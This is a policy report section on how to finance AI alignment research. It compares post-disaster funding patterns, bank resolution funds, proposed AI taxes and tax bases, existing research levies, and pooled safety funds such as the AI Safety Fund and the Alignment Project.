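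Research after SARS traced the virus to animals sold in markets and later to horseshoe bats. Laboratories also found that some similar bat viruses were only a few mutations away from infecting human cells, according to InSight+'s *For experts who study coronaviruses, a grim vindication*. The number of NIH coronavirus grants rose from 28 in 2002 to 103 in 2008, but then declined as Ebola and Zika took priority, InSight+ reports. In Europe, governments launched joint research programmes after SARS, but the 2008 financial crisis squeezed them out, the virologist Bruno Canard told Medical Xpress (2020).

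Hot Air's *Scientists were close to a coronavirus vaccine years ago* (2020), a repost of another outlet's story, reports that Peter Hotez's team in Texas had a SARS vaccine ready for human trials in 2016 but could not find funding for the trials. It's unclear how much the trials would have helped against COVID-19, since the vaccine targeted a different strain. The scientists who spoke of a missed chance in early 2020 were also speaking with hindsight, and their own field had lost the money.

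Still, half-finished research can be worth very little, and the ten-year example left this out. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a funder cancels the programme just before it produces results, after spending the full $100m. The expected net benefit of waiting for the accident then falls from $170m to 0.7 × $270m – $100m = $89m, and that of starting early falls from $250m to $145m. Starting early is still better, but a guarantee that the programme will finish is worth $81m if it starts after the accident and $105m if it starts early, which is about as much as the research costs.

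Funding for COVID-19 research followed the same pattern, with much larger sums. Donors pledged $8bn for research in one day in May 2020, according to Research Professional News' *Infectious disease outbreaks see huge spikes in R&D funding* (2020). Fleming, Smith and colleagues mapped grants for coronavirus vaccines from 2020 to 2025 and found an early surge followed by a steep decline, especially in the United States. The NIH has ended a $577m programme to develop drugs against the COVID-19 virus and six other types of virus, Scientific American reports. The pandemic killed more than seven million people, so even a disaster this large doesn't seem to secure lasting research funding.

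### Bank funds filled before and after a failure

Banking allows a direct comparison between paying before harm and paying after it. The European Union and the United States both have funds for resolution, the process of winding up or restructuring a failing bank without letting its collapse spread. These funds cover the costs of a failure, not research.

In the EU's scheme, banks pay into a fund in advance. The law required every bank in 21 countries to pay a yearly levy until the fund held at least 1% of covered deposits, the savings that guarantee schemes protect. Reaching that target took eight years. The 2023 levy of €11.3bn was due to bring the total to about €77.6bn, according to the Single Resolution Board's *2023 marks end of ‘build-up’ phase of SRF* (2023). The Single Resolution Board (2026) announced that banks did not have to contribute in 2026, for the third year in a row, because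 the fund held more than €81bn at the end of 2025. The Board checks the total every year and can charge banks again if the fund drops below its target.

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the United States collects money for its liquidation fund after a large financial firm fails, rather than in advance (Wilmarth, 2011). The Treasury lends the money first. If the failed firm can't repay it, the government recovers it from creditors who received more than they would have in an ordinary liquidation. If that is not enough, the government charges other large financial firms, which in 2016 included bank groups with more than $50bn in assets (House Financial Services Committee, 2016).

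Suppose one of ten equal banks fails, leaving $9bn of losses that its own assets can't cover. If all ten banks paid in advance, each contributed $0.9bn, including the one that failed. If the government collects the money afterwards, the nine survivors pay $1bn each and the failed bank pays nothing more. The survivors also have to pay just after a crisis, when they can least afford it. But collecting afterwards lets banks use their money until one fails, whereas they can no longer use the EU's €81bn.

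In AI, too, a startup whose triage tool injures hundreds of patients may be bankrupt by the time anyone sets up a research fund, leaving its more careful competitors to pay. Under an advance levy, the startup would have contributed something while it was still in business.

A government that wants research to begin straight after an accident could use the American method of lending the money from the treasury and recovering it from the industry later. Scientists would not have to wait for companies to agree on shares, or for a deal like BP's, which took 19 months to complete. But the law has to authorise the loan in advance, and somebody must choose what to study.

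The EU's target for its resolution fund would be a bad model for research. Contributions to a resolution fund can stop once it holds enough money for a possible failure, but a research fund is useful only when it spends its money, and it needs new money for as long as AI systems keep changing. A research scheme could still copy the EU's yearly check, which can restart payments without a new law.

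Even the EU's advance fund, which sets money aside for future crises, was a response to a past one. Lawmakers created it in 2014, six years after the 2008 financial crisis, and it took until the end of 2023 to fill.

Dodd-Frank also created something closer to a research levy by making large financial firms pay for the Office of Financial Research, which studies threats to the financial system. In 2012, four years after the crisis, the Treasury Department issued the rule that set up the charge. It originally applied to bank groups with at least $50bn in assets, but Congress raised the threshold to $250bn in 2018, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Treasury's Assessment Program*. The charge continued because it was written into law, but the higher threshold excused some of the firms that had been paying it.

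### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters give elected governments a reason to spend more before disasters happen. They combined results from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in 3,141 counties. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings in each election.

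Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05bn a year on relief and $195m on preparedness. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports a similar imbalance for 1985 to 2010, with 97% of federal disaster money going to relief.

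Healy and Malhotra estimated that raising preparedness spending by 1% over two election cycles, or about $6.7m, cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47bn a cycle, so the saving was about $49m, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood defences keep working after that cycle. Assuming an interest rate of 4% and wear of 6% a year, each dollar spent saved about $15 in total.

Healy and Malhotra's standard error implies a wide 95% range, roughly $1.60 to $13 saved per dollar spent in a single cycle, though even the low end is more than the cost. The estimate is also an average, and governments tend to do the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would probably save less than the last one did.

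The figure of 0.105 corresponds to responsiveness in the rule for sizing a sector budget, and is very close to the 0.1 in the earlier bank example. If responsiveness stayed constant as spending rose, preparedness spending under the rule would have been about six times as high, even counting only one cycle's savings. This gap shows how far a government can underspend when voters don't notice prevention. Most of the money went on things like flood control, so the result is not a guide to how well AI research would work.

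It is less clear why voters ignored preparedness. Healy and Malhotra expected them to favour spending close to an election, or large, visible projects, but found little sign of either. They did find that voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris. This is discouraging for alignment research, whose benefits are shared and mostly invisible.

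Later research is more encouraging. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes another study, which found that opposition to preparedness came from a lack of information about its advantages, not a lack of experience with disasters. These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's, because people may well support prevention when someone explains it to them and still fail to reward a politician for prevention they never heard about.

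Making the spending visible might therefore help. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1m each to work with local businesses and leaders on preparing for disasters. The Democrats held the presidency at the time, and between 1996 and 2000 the change in their vote share was 1.9% more favourable in the counties that received grants than elsewhere, although other differences between the counties could explain this. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck near Seattle. Project Impact later got some of the credit for limiting the damage there.

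### Successes that nobody sees

When a flood barrier holds or a reactor runs normally, nobody can observe the disaster that would otherwise have happened. The benefits of an AI levy would be similarly hard to see. If hospitals paid $20m a year for research and serious triage errors stayed rare, they would disagree about whether the research was working or had never been needed. Crashes involving driverless cars are at least easier to count than triage errors.

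These cases are also a biased sample because they are famous. People remember Deepwater Horizon and Three Mile Island partly because so much changed afterwards. Disasters that led to no new research are easier to forget, and when an industry paid early and avoided a disaster, there is no event to remember. New money probably arrives within a year of a disaster less often than these examples suggest, and early funding may have succeeded more often than anyone can show.

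There is also no controlled comparison. The Gulf programme and SARS research differed in who paid, whether the payer was to blame and whether the danger seemed over, so we can't tell how much BP's ten-year promise contributed to the difference in how long they lasted. Healy and Malhotra come closest because they compare thousands of counties, but governments don't allocate preparedness money at random.

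### How long attention lasts

| Disaster | First response | Who paid | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | INPO founded after 9 months, with $11m for its first full year | Nuclear operators | Still running, with about $118m a year |
| SARS, 2003 | US institute's funding raised to $51m within months | Taxpayers | US coronavirus grants peaked in 2008, then fell |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | $3.6bn from Congress for flood control in 2006 | Taxpayers | Local concern about levees collapsed by mid-2008 |
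| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | $500m promised after 5 weeks | BP | Ran for its planned ten years |

Polls in New Orleans, which Healy and Malhotra cite, show how fast public attention can fade. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, less than three years after Hurricane Katrina devastated the city, only 2% of voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions were different, so the real fall was smaller. An earlier hurricane led to a levee project there in 1965, due to be finished by 1978. The date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and the levees were still incomplete when Katrina hit.

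Judging from these few cases, strong support seems to last about two to five years after a disaster. A three-year study of triage tools could fit into that period if it started promptly, but a ten-year programme could not. The safety commitments that AI companies made in September 2026 could lose support just as quickly.

Whoever sets up a fund after an accident should therefore use the first year or two to secure money for the whole programme. A promise of future budgets offers limited protection, as the NIH showed when it cancelled a programme already under way. It is safer to collect the money at the start and give it to a body the payers don't control, or to make continued payment a condition of something companies need, as INPO planned to do with insurance.

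## Levies and earmarked taxes

Companies owe a levy every year until the law changes, so it can fund research long after voters have forgotten the accident that prompted it. To create one, a legislature must decide what the money is for, who pays, what the levy is charged on and at what rate, who collects it, and how to stop a later government from spending it on something else.

### What the levy is for

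*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI. A tax can discourage a harmful activity by making it more expensive. It can move money from companies that profit from AI to people who bear its costs, such as residents whose electricity bills rise when a data centre opens nearby. It can also pay for oversight, including auditors, standards, testing tools and incident records.

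A levy for alignment research is closest to a tax that pays for oversight, but auditors check models with existing methods, while alignment research produces better ones. Faivre and Cen argue that oversight needs its own income because yearly budgets depend on political priorities. For 2026, Congress gave NIST, the US standards agency, at least $55m for AI research, with up to $10m for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

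A tax meant to reduce harm should fall on the harmful activity, or on something measurable that is closely related to it. A levy meant to fund research can fall on sales or customers instead, because it only has to raise a steady sum.

It is hard for one charge both to change behaviour and to raise money. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out that a tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks its own revenue, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. In the earlier hospital example, AI triage tools seriously harmed 200 patients a year, so a charge of $100,000 per case would raise the $20m that the research needs. The fund would lose half its income if hospitals halved the number of cases, or if they stopped reporting half of them.

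### Where AI tax proposals would send the money

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts the options by who would pay: ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on employers that automate work, and five changes to general taxes. According to the paper's summary, taxes could raise revenue, make companies pay their fair share, charge data centres for the costs they impose on communities, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check corporate power. The summary doesn't mention safety research.

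American politicians' proposals from 2025 and 2026 have similar aims. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) and *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describe most of those in the table, and Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* covers Steyer's. A token is a small unit of text or other data that an AI model processes, and AI companies often charge by the token.

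| Proposal | Charge | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Rep. Casar) | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is more; the rates rise with unemployment | A public jobs programme |
| Data Center Community Reinvestment Act (Rep. Salinas) | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at data centres above 1 megawatt | Public lands, housing, waste clean-up, infrastructure |
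| Draft by Sen. Wyden | A share of data-centre operators' receipts | Undecided, but displaced workers are a priority |
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Sen. Sanders) | A one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, paid in shares | A public fund that could pay money to Americans |
| AI Horizon Fund (Sen. Kelly) | No rate yet | Workers and infrastructure, with some testing and research |
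| Token tax (Tom Steyer, candidate for governor of California) | A fraction of a cent per unit of data | A sovereign wealth fund |

None of these proposals reserves a fixed sum or share for alignment research. Kelly's fund comes closest. *AI for America*, from Senator Kelly's office, suggests that the fund could pay for research on responsible AI and support government agencies that test AI products for misuse before release. Casar's bill aims to create jobs in fields that include scientific research, so a safety laboratory might qualify for a grant. The Sanders bill mentions safe development, according to text from Senator Sanders's office, but as a reason to give the public a say through ownership.

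The electricity charge could provide plenty of money for research if a legislature reserved part of the revenue. Salinas expects the charge to raise $1.76bn a year, almost as much as the 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin expected to give to AI safety in 2026. A fifth of the charge's revenue would be $352m. Leddy also cites Brookings writers Patel and Gordon, who doubt that an AI tax could raise enough to help much with the national debt. That is a fair criticism of a general AI tax, but a research levy needs to raise far less.

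### What to charge for

A levy on profits would miss three of the leading developers. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

| Base | What it measures well | How companies can avoid it | Does it track risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | Commercial size | Sell AI in a bundle and assign the price to other products | Weakly |
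| Tokens | Amount of use | Count tokens differently, or run a model in-house | Partly, since more use means more chances of error |
| Training compute | Scale of development | Train abroad, or stay just below a threshold | Best for dangers that come with very powerful models |
| Chips | Computing capacity | Stock up before the levy starts, or rent chips abroad | Weakly, since the same chip can run a triage tool or a game |
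| Data-centre electricity | Strain on the grid | Build elsewhere | Hardly at all |
| Training data | Use of other people's work and records | Switch to computer-generated data | Poorly |
| Insured people or patients | Number of people a sector serves | Few ways, since companies already count them | Shows how many people could suffer harm, but not how good the tools are |
| Assets | Size of a financial firm | Stay below a threshold | Shows how much damage a failure could do, but not how likely it is |

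AI companies already count tokens for billing, as Casar's op-ed in The American Prospect points out, which could make them a convenient basis for a levy. But a token is not a standard unit. Irwin and colleagues explain that the number of tokens in a sentence can vary with its language and the software that splits it up. A developer could reduce the levy it owes by changing that software.

Casar's bill deals with this by using two tax bases. In an interview reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar says the second base is there to stop companies from gaming the definition. At the starting rates, a company with $100m of AI revenue owes at least $3m. The token charge exceeds that only if its tokens are worth more than $150m, which might happen if the company gives away a lot of usage or hides the price in a bundle.

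Somebody also has to check the number of tokens, and Irwin and colleagues would give this task to the cloud companies that supply the computing power. A cloud company would first try to verify the number from outside the model. If that failed, it would charge a rate based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would look inside the system. This arrangement is less convincing when a developer owns its data centres, as Google does, because the developer would be checking itself.

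Two exemptions in these designs would be a problem for funding research on medical or financial AI. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt, as would many of the tools that hospitals and banks buy. The second exemption concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, a company that deploys such a model would pay the tax only if it used the model to cut workforce costs, so a hospital that triaged more patients with the same staff would owe nothing.

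A charge on training compute avoids some of this and falls on the developers of the most powerful models. But the Tax Policy Center observes that the charge's base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. The charge could also discourage useful work. Faivre and Cen warn that a charge on all training would push companies towards off-the-shelf models. For example, a hospital that fine-tuned a triage tool on its own patients would pay more than one that used the tool unchanged.

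Data taxes have a similar flaw. One of Faivre and Cen's ideas for compensating artists and writers is a tax based on the number of training examples that are not computer-generated. That might make sense for creative work, but it would penalise a developer that made a diagnostic tool safer by gathering records from more kinds of patient.

Some tax bases, such as AI revenue, also require a definition of AI. Faivre and Cen point out that a charge on all the electricity data centres use does not. However, such a charge also falls on computing unrelated to AI. Where a law needs a definition, they suggest relying on companies' marketing, so that a company that advertises its product as AI pays the tax. This could discourage companies from exaggerating their use of AI, but a company could avoid the tax by calling its credit model "advanced statistics".

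The Tax Foundation, a research group that Leddy cites, warns that ending tax breaks for American data centres could drive investment overseas. Companies can move data centres much more easily than they can move their customers, so a levy on sales to customers within the country is harder to avoid, and it applies to both foreign and domestic developers. A levy on patients is even harder to avoid, because a hospital can't relocate to save a dollar per patient.

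The relocation objection is also weaker for research levies because they can be small. A developer with $20bn of domestic sales would owe $600m at Casar's 3% rate, but only $10m at 0.05%. Few companies of that size would rearrange their business to save $10m.

### Setting the rate

A law can fix the rate and let the revenue vary, or it can fix the research budget and calculate the rate each year:

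rate = research budget / total base

If developers sell $200bn of AI services in a country and the budget is $100m, the levy rate is 0.05%. That adds 50 cents to the cost of supplying a $1,000 subscription. If developers pass on 80% of this, as in the earlier incidence example, the customer pays 40 cents more. The objection that customers will end up paying is correct but not very important at this rate.

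Fixed rates work less well in an industry that grows as fast as AI. In the hospital example, the best research budget was $10m when AI tools triaged 8.3 million patients a year, and $20m at 16.7 million. A fee of $1.20 per patient would raise the right amount in either case. But at 66.7 million patients the same fee would raise $80m, twice the best budget at that volume. Setting the budget first and letting the fee fall as patient numbers grow would work better, perhaps with a maximum fee so that hospitals can plan.

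Exemptions for small companies can also encourage larger ones to split up. Suppose a 3% charge applies to all of a developer's sales once they reach $1bn. A developer that reached that threshold would suddenly owe $30m, so it might split itself in two. Faivre and Cen warn that thresholds encourage this sort of restructuring. Exempting the first $1bn of every developer's sales removes the jump, because a developer with $1.01bn of sales would pay only on the last $10m.

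A flat charge also gives nobody a reason to be safer. Varying the rate by activity helps a little. Britain's gambling levy charges online operators 1.1% and bingo halls 0.2%, but an online operator pays 1.1% however well it treats its customers.

Faivre and Cen discuss lower rates for AI systems that do well on public safety tests, but note that companies could learn to pass the tests without becoming much safer. Insurance premiums can follow an individual company's risk more closely than such rates can. It is probably best to accept that a research levy won't make companies careful, and to keep other rules that do. Faivre and Cen also worry that companies may treat a tax as permission to keep causing harm. The law should therefore say that paying the levy is no defence in a lawsuit.

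### Three levies that pay for research

Governments already charge health insurers, banks and gambling companies for research.

| | US health insurance fee | US charge on large financial firms | British gambling levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Insurers, and employers that fund their own health plans | Bank groups with at least $250bn of assets, the most globally important banks and some other firms | Licensed gambling companies |
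| Rate | $3.84 per insured person per year | $1.11 per $1m of assets for six months | Mostly 0.1% to 1.1% of stakes minus winnings |
| Yield | Probably more than $575m a year | $94.2m in 2025, with $52m expected in 2027 | Just under £120m in the first year |
| Research share | Almost all | About 15% of spending in 2025 | 20% |

The health insurance fee supports the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which funds comparisons of existing treatments to find which work best. Sector research on diagnostic tools would do something similar. Insurers and employers multiply the number of people they cover by the year's rate and pay once a year on an ordinary tax form, according to the IRS's *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund fee (IRC 4375, 4376, and 4377)*. More than 150 million Americans have private cover, so the fee should raise more than $575m. Adding about 13 cents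 per person would pay for the $20m triage programme.

The rate began at $1 in 2012, doubled the following year and has since risen with national health spending, so Congress doesn't have to vote on each increase. In December 2019 Congress extended the fee for ten years, and it is now due to end in 2029.

Government programmes such as Medicare, which mainly covers older people, don't pay the fee, though their patients benefit from the research. From 2011 to 2019 Congress also put taxpayers' money directly into the trust fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) Budget*. A share of the fund goes to AHRQ, a federal health research agency. GAO's *Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a report by Congress's auditors, found that PCORI evaluates its efforts to get results into use, but that AHRQ had not done so for all of its work.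 A levy for AI research should pay for that kind of follow-up, because a study of triage errors can prevent them only if hospitals act on it.

A charge on large financial firms pays for the Office of Financial Research. The Treasury sets a budget for each half-year and divides it among the firms in proportion to their assets. For April to September 2026, the budget was $23.7m and the firms' assets totalled $21.3tn, according to the office. A bank with $1tn of assets therefore owed about $1.1m. The charge also funds the council of regulators that the office serves, and some of the cost of preparing to wind up failing firms.

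The Office of Financial Research spends only a small part of its budget on research. Its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* shows that its research centre spent $14.7m of a total of $100.5m in 2025, or about 15%. Technology took 38%, leadership and support 26%, and data collection 21%. Some of the spending on data and technology also helps researchers, so the true share is higher. Still, a law that creates a levy for alignment research should set a minimum share for the research itself, or much of the money could go on running the organisation.

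Britain's gambling levy replaced a system in which companies had to contribute to research, education or treatment but chose which organisations to pay. According to Vixio's *UK Gambling Act Review*, the industry gave about 0.1% of its profits through one charity, GambleAware, and the largest operators separately gave 1% of their yield to preventing harm. Since April 2025 the Gambling Commission, which licenses the companies, has collected a compulsory levy. Half the money goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research, according to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*, which also lists the rates. Online and other remote operators paid about 83% of the first year's total, according to Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2025).

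The research share came to £22.1m in 2025–26. *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*, from the national research funder UKRI, lists what the money had paid for so far: a centre led by four universities, 19 research partnerships, 32 rapid evidence reviews and four policy fellowships. UKRI expects to spend £20m to £25m a year until 2030, which is long enough for studies that follow people over several years.

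The change was harder for charities that had relied on voluntary payments. In March 2026 the government was still inviting them to apply to a temporary fund while it set up permanent arrangements, according to Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026). An AI levy could cause a similar gap, because developers and donors might cut their grants as soon as the law passed, a year or more before the new money reached researchers. A government could avoid the gap by lending the fund its first year's budget.

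### Keeping the money for its purpose

The US Nuclear Waste Fund collected plenty of money but never achieved its purpose. From 1983, electricity companies paid a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear power they sold. In return, the Department of Energy promised to start taking away their used fuel by 31 January 1998. It planned to bury the fuel under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but the state fought the plan, the Obama administration abandoned it, and no permanent repository has opened.

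In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the department to stop charging for a service it had no plan to provide, and the fee fell to zero in May 2014. By then the fund held more than $30bn. Taxpayers have also paid the companies over $10bn in damages, because the fuel is still at their plants.

The budget rules that applied to the fees could also affect a research fund, although local opposition to a burial site would not. The fees counted as federal income, so collecting them and leaving them unspent made the deficit look smaller. The department needed Congress's approval each year to spend the fees, and that spending competed with other programmes under the same limits.

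Kelly's proposal would avoid this problem by letting the AI Horizon Fund spend money without a yearly vote. The Office of Financial Research already has that freedom, but it has not been enough to protect the office from cuts. The office had 196 staff when President Trump's second term began. By March 2026 it had about 100 and was preparing to cut that to 70, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026). Spending by its research centre is due to fall from $14.7m in 2025 to $8.5m in 2027.

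The financial firms pay for the office, so these cuts lower what the firms owe without reducing the federal deficit. The rate for April to September 2026 was half that of the previous six months. Reserving a levy for research can stop a government from spending the money on something else, but the government can still collect less and do less research. A minimum budget set in law would make such cuts harder.

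Fixed shares offer some protection too. The gambling levy's split is published, so it is easy to notice if ministers move money from research to treatment. But ministers and the Treasury still have to approve the allocations, according to SBC News (2025).

In the United States, Congress may find it easier to create a levy than to protect the money it raises. Faivre and Cen list one advantage of taxes as the Senate's ability to pass them by a simple majority, through a procedure called budget reconciliation. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use that procedure to more or less abolish the Office of Financial Research, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision didn't qualify. The same rules might exclude clauses about who chooses research projects, since these hardly affect the budget.

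The companies that pay the levy will have years to lobby for exemptions. Faivre and Cen point out that AI companies are rich and organised, while the people who would benefit from an AI tax are scattered. Reviewing the levy every few years helps correct the rate, but each review gives the companies another chance to lobby. The law could limit this by keeping the existing levy in force unless the legislature votes to change it.

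The rules for a levy should also say what happens if the government fails to spend the money. The court's ruling on nuclear waste protected the companies that were paying, but the spent fuel stayed at their plants. A research levy could have a better remedy, with any money the government hasn't committed within two years passing automatically to another research funder. This is possible because many organisations can run a grant competition, whereas only the federal government could open a nuclear waste repository.

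## Pooled research funds and how to keep them independent

A levy raises money, but somebody still has to choose which research to fund. A pooled fund gives that choice to one body, which can pay for projects that no single company would support, including those whose results rivals could use. But the companies paying into an AI pool usually have a conflict of interest, because they sell the products that the research examines.

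### How a pool works

The payers first need a formula for splitting the cost. Suppose four developers with yearly sales of $50bn, $30bn, $15bn and $5bn want to raise $100m a year. Equal payments of $25m would take 0.5% of the smallest developer's sales but only 0.05% of the largest's. If each paid 0.1% of sales instead, the largest would supply half the money, and the fund's staff would hesitate to approve a project that company disliked. If a government provided half the budget, the largest developer's share would fall to a quarter. The members could also agree to give two years' notice before leaving, so that a company that left over an unwelcome finding would still owe two more payments. That would also limit free riding, though only among companies that had joined.

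Payers can reasonably set a pool's broad purpose and ask for audited accounts, but they should not choose the projects or be able to dismiss the people who do. BP accepted this after Deepwater Horizon, when a board of scientists chose the projects without its involvement. Even a small veto can do a lot of damage. If each of the four developers may block five of every 100 proposals, each will probably block the five most likely to expose faults in its own models. The fund then loses the 20 proposals that hospitals and banks most want to see.

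The Alignment Project, a pooled fund run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows how selection can work. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff scored each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and team ability, and shortlisted 101. The institute then helped the shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals and funded 60, or about one in 13 of the original applications.

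Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted at the launch that the project's advisory board included Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board. OpenAI later became one of the funders. There is no sign that this affected any grant, but a pool should publish such links and exclude people with a stake in a decision from taking part in it.

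Researchers also need a contract that lets them publish without the payers' consent. Suppose ten teams study a training method that makes no difference to safety. By chance, two find that it helps, two find that it does harm and six find no effect. If the payers release only the two studies that found a benefit, hospitals will pay for a method that doesn't work. A short delay is reasonable when a paper describes a way to make models break their rules, since developers need time to fix the fault. But the fund should set the length of the delay, up to a fixed maximum, because the developer always has a reason to ask for longer.

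Competition law matters because the payers are rivals. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used an agreement to share research and patents to slow the development of pollution controls. If no company could gain an advantage from cleaner engines, none had much reason to hurry. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. An AI research pool could slow progress on safety in the same way if its members agreed to adopt new safety methods only when everyone was ready.

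Competition law can allow genuine joint research. In the United States, courts weigh its benefits against any harm to competition, and a venture that notifies the authorities risks having to pay only for the damage it causes, instead of three times as much. The European Union automatically exempts research agreements between competitors if their combined market share is at most 25%. The leading AI developers may well exceed that, in which case they would have to justify their agreement on its merits. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that an independent non-profit administrator would help with competition concerns. Such an administrator would help more if members stayed free to do their own safety research, never discussed prices or release dates at the fund's meetings, and let companies outside the pool use the results.

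### The AI pools so far

AI companies have so far contributed to two research pools, and Nvidia has offered a large gift of its own.

| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project | Nvidia's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Over $10m | Over £27m | Computing valued at $250m over five years |
| Payers | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and donors | Governments, companies and donors | Nvidia |
| Run by | The Frontier Model Forum, which the four companies founded | UK AI Security Institute | Providers not yet chosen |
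| Status | Two rounds of grants made, remainder kept for narrow projects | Over 60 projects funded, closed to applications | Nothing contracted by mid-October 2026 |

The AI Safety Fund dates from October 2023. Its whole budget is about 0.5% of what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026 alone. When the fund made its first grants, the non-profit Meridian Institute administered it independently, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, which the fund's corporate funders founded, has managed the money itself since then, according to its *AI Safety Fund*.

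In December 2025 the fund announced a second round of grants, worth more than $5m, for 11 teams chosen from over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists two projects on systems of many interacting AI agents. This is encouraging because Delaney and colleagues' review found no company papers on multi-agent safety. Even a pool that companies mostly pay for may therefore support work that they neglect in their own laboratories. However, the calls for proposals went out in late 2024, when Meridian still ran the fund, so the projects chosen next will be a better test of the Forum's management. About a year passed between the calls and the announcement, which shows how slow a small fund can be.

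The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with about £15m and grew to £27m when OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined, with OpenAI contributing £5.6m, about a fifth of the total. Individual grants range from £50,000 to £1m. When the institute announced the first 60 projects in February 2026, it said that applications for another round would open in the summer. It now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants (*The Alignment Project*). Researchers who hired staff in the hope of a second grant will probably need to find other funding.

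A shortage of public money doesn't seem to be why outside researchers are left waiting. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120m for the institute's testing and research, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). But a government that can move money between its own testing and outside grants can delay the grants. A pool meant to support long projects should commit money to later rounds when it opens the first.

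Nvidia's offer is also uncertain. The company promised computing worth $50m a year for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) reports that the providers, technical design and commercial terms had not yet been agreed on 14 October 2026. Most of the computing would go to the wider British safety community, with a share for groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London.

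This is a gift rather than a pool because it has only one payer, which has a commercial interest in how researchers use it. The computing would come from Nvidia's cloud partners and run on Nvidia chips, and the planned research uses Nvidia's software for running agents. That research may still be useful, but a team trying to show that a rival's design was safer would have reason to look for other support.

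Companies like to give computing because supplying it costs them less than its listed price. If a developer gives $10m of credits for its models and spends $3m supplying them, the gift is worth much less to the pool than $10m in cash. The credits are worth even less to a team that needs another engineer or someone to collect patient records. They can also let a company see how researchers are testing its model. The Alignment Project includes £5m of cloud credits from Amazon, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200m of model credits to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. A contribution formula should count credits at what they cost to supply and require a minimum share in cash.

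### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would have more influence than any of these funds. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. At the time, its planners were still considering candidates for chief executive.

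*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority would write rules for pre-release tests and incident reports, and decide which outside auditors are qualified. Its planners had not decided whether it should also test models itself, according to a Chinese-language summary by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Some planners think the US government's testing centre has too few resources for the job. Research grants are not among the functions reported so far, so the authority seems likely to increase demand for testing methods without funding their development.

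The standards body's financing is also unsettled. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came up with the idea and wrote in July that the money would "likely mostly come from industry". He wanted enough to hire leading technical staff and pay for large-scale tests.

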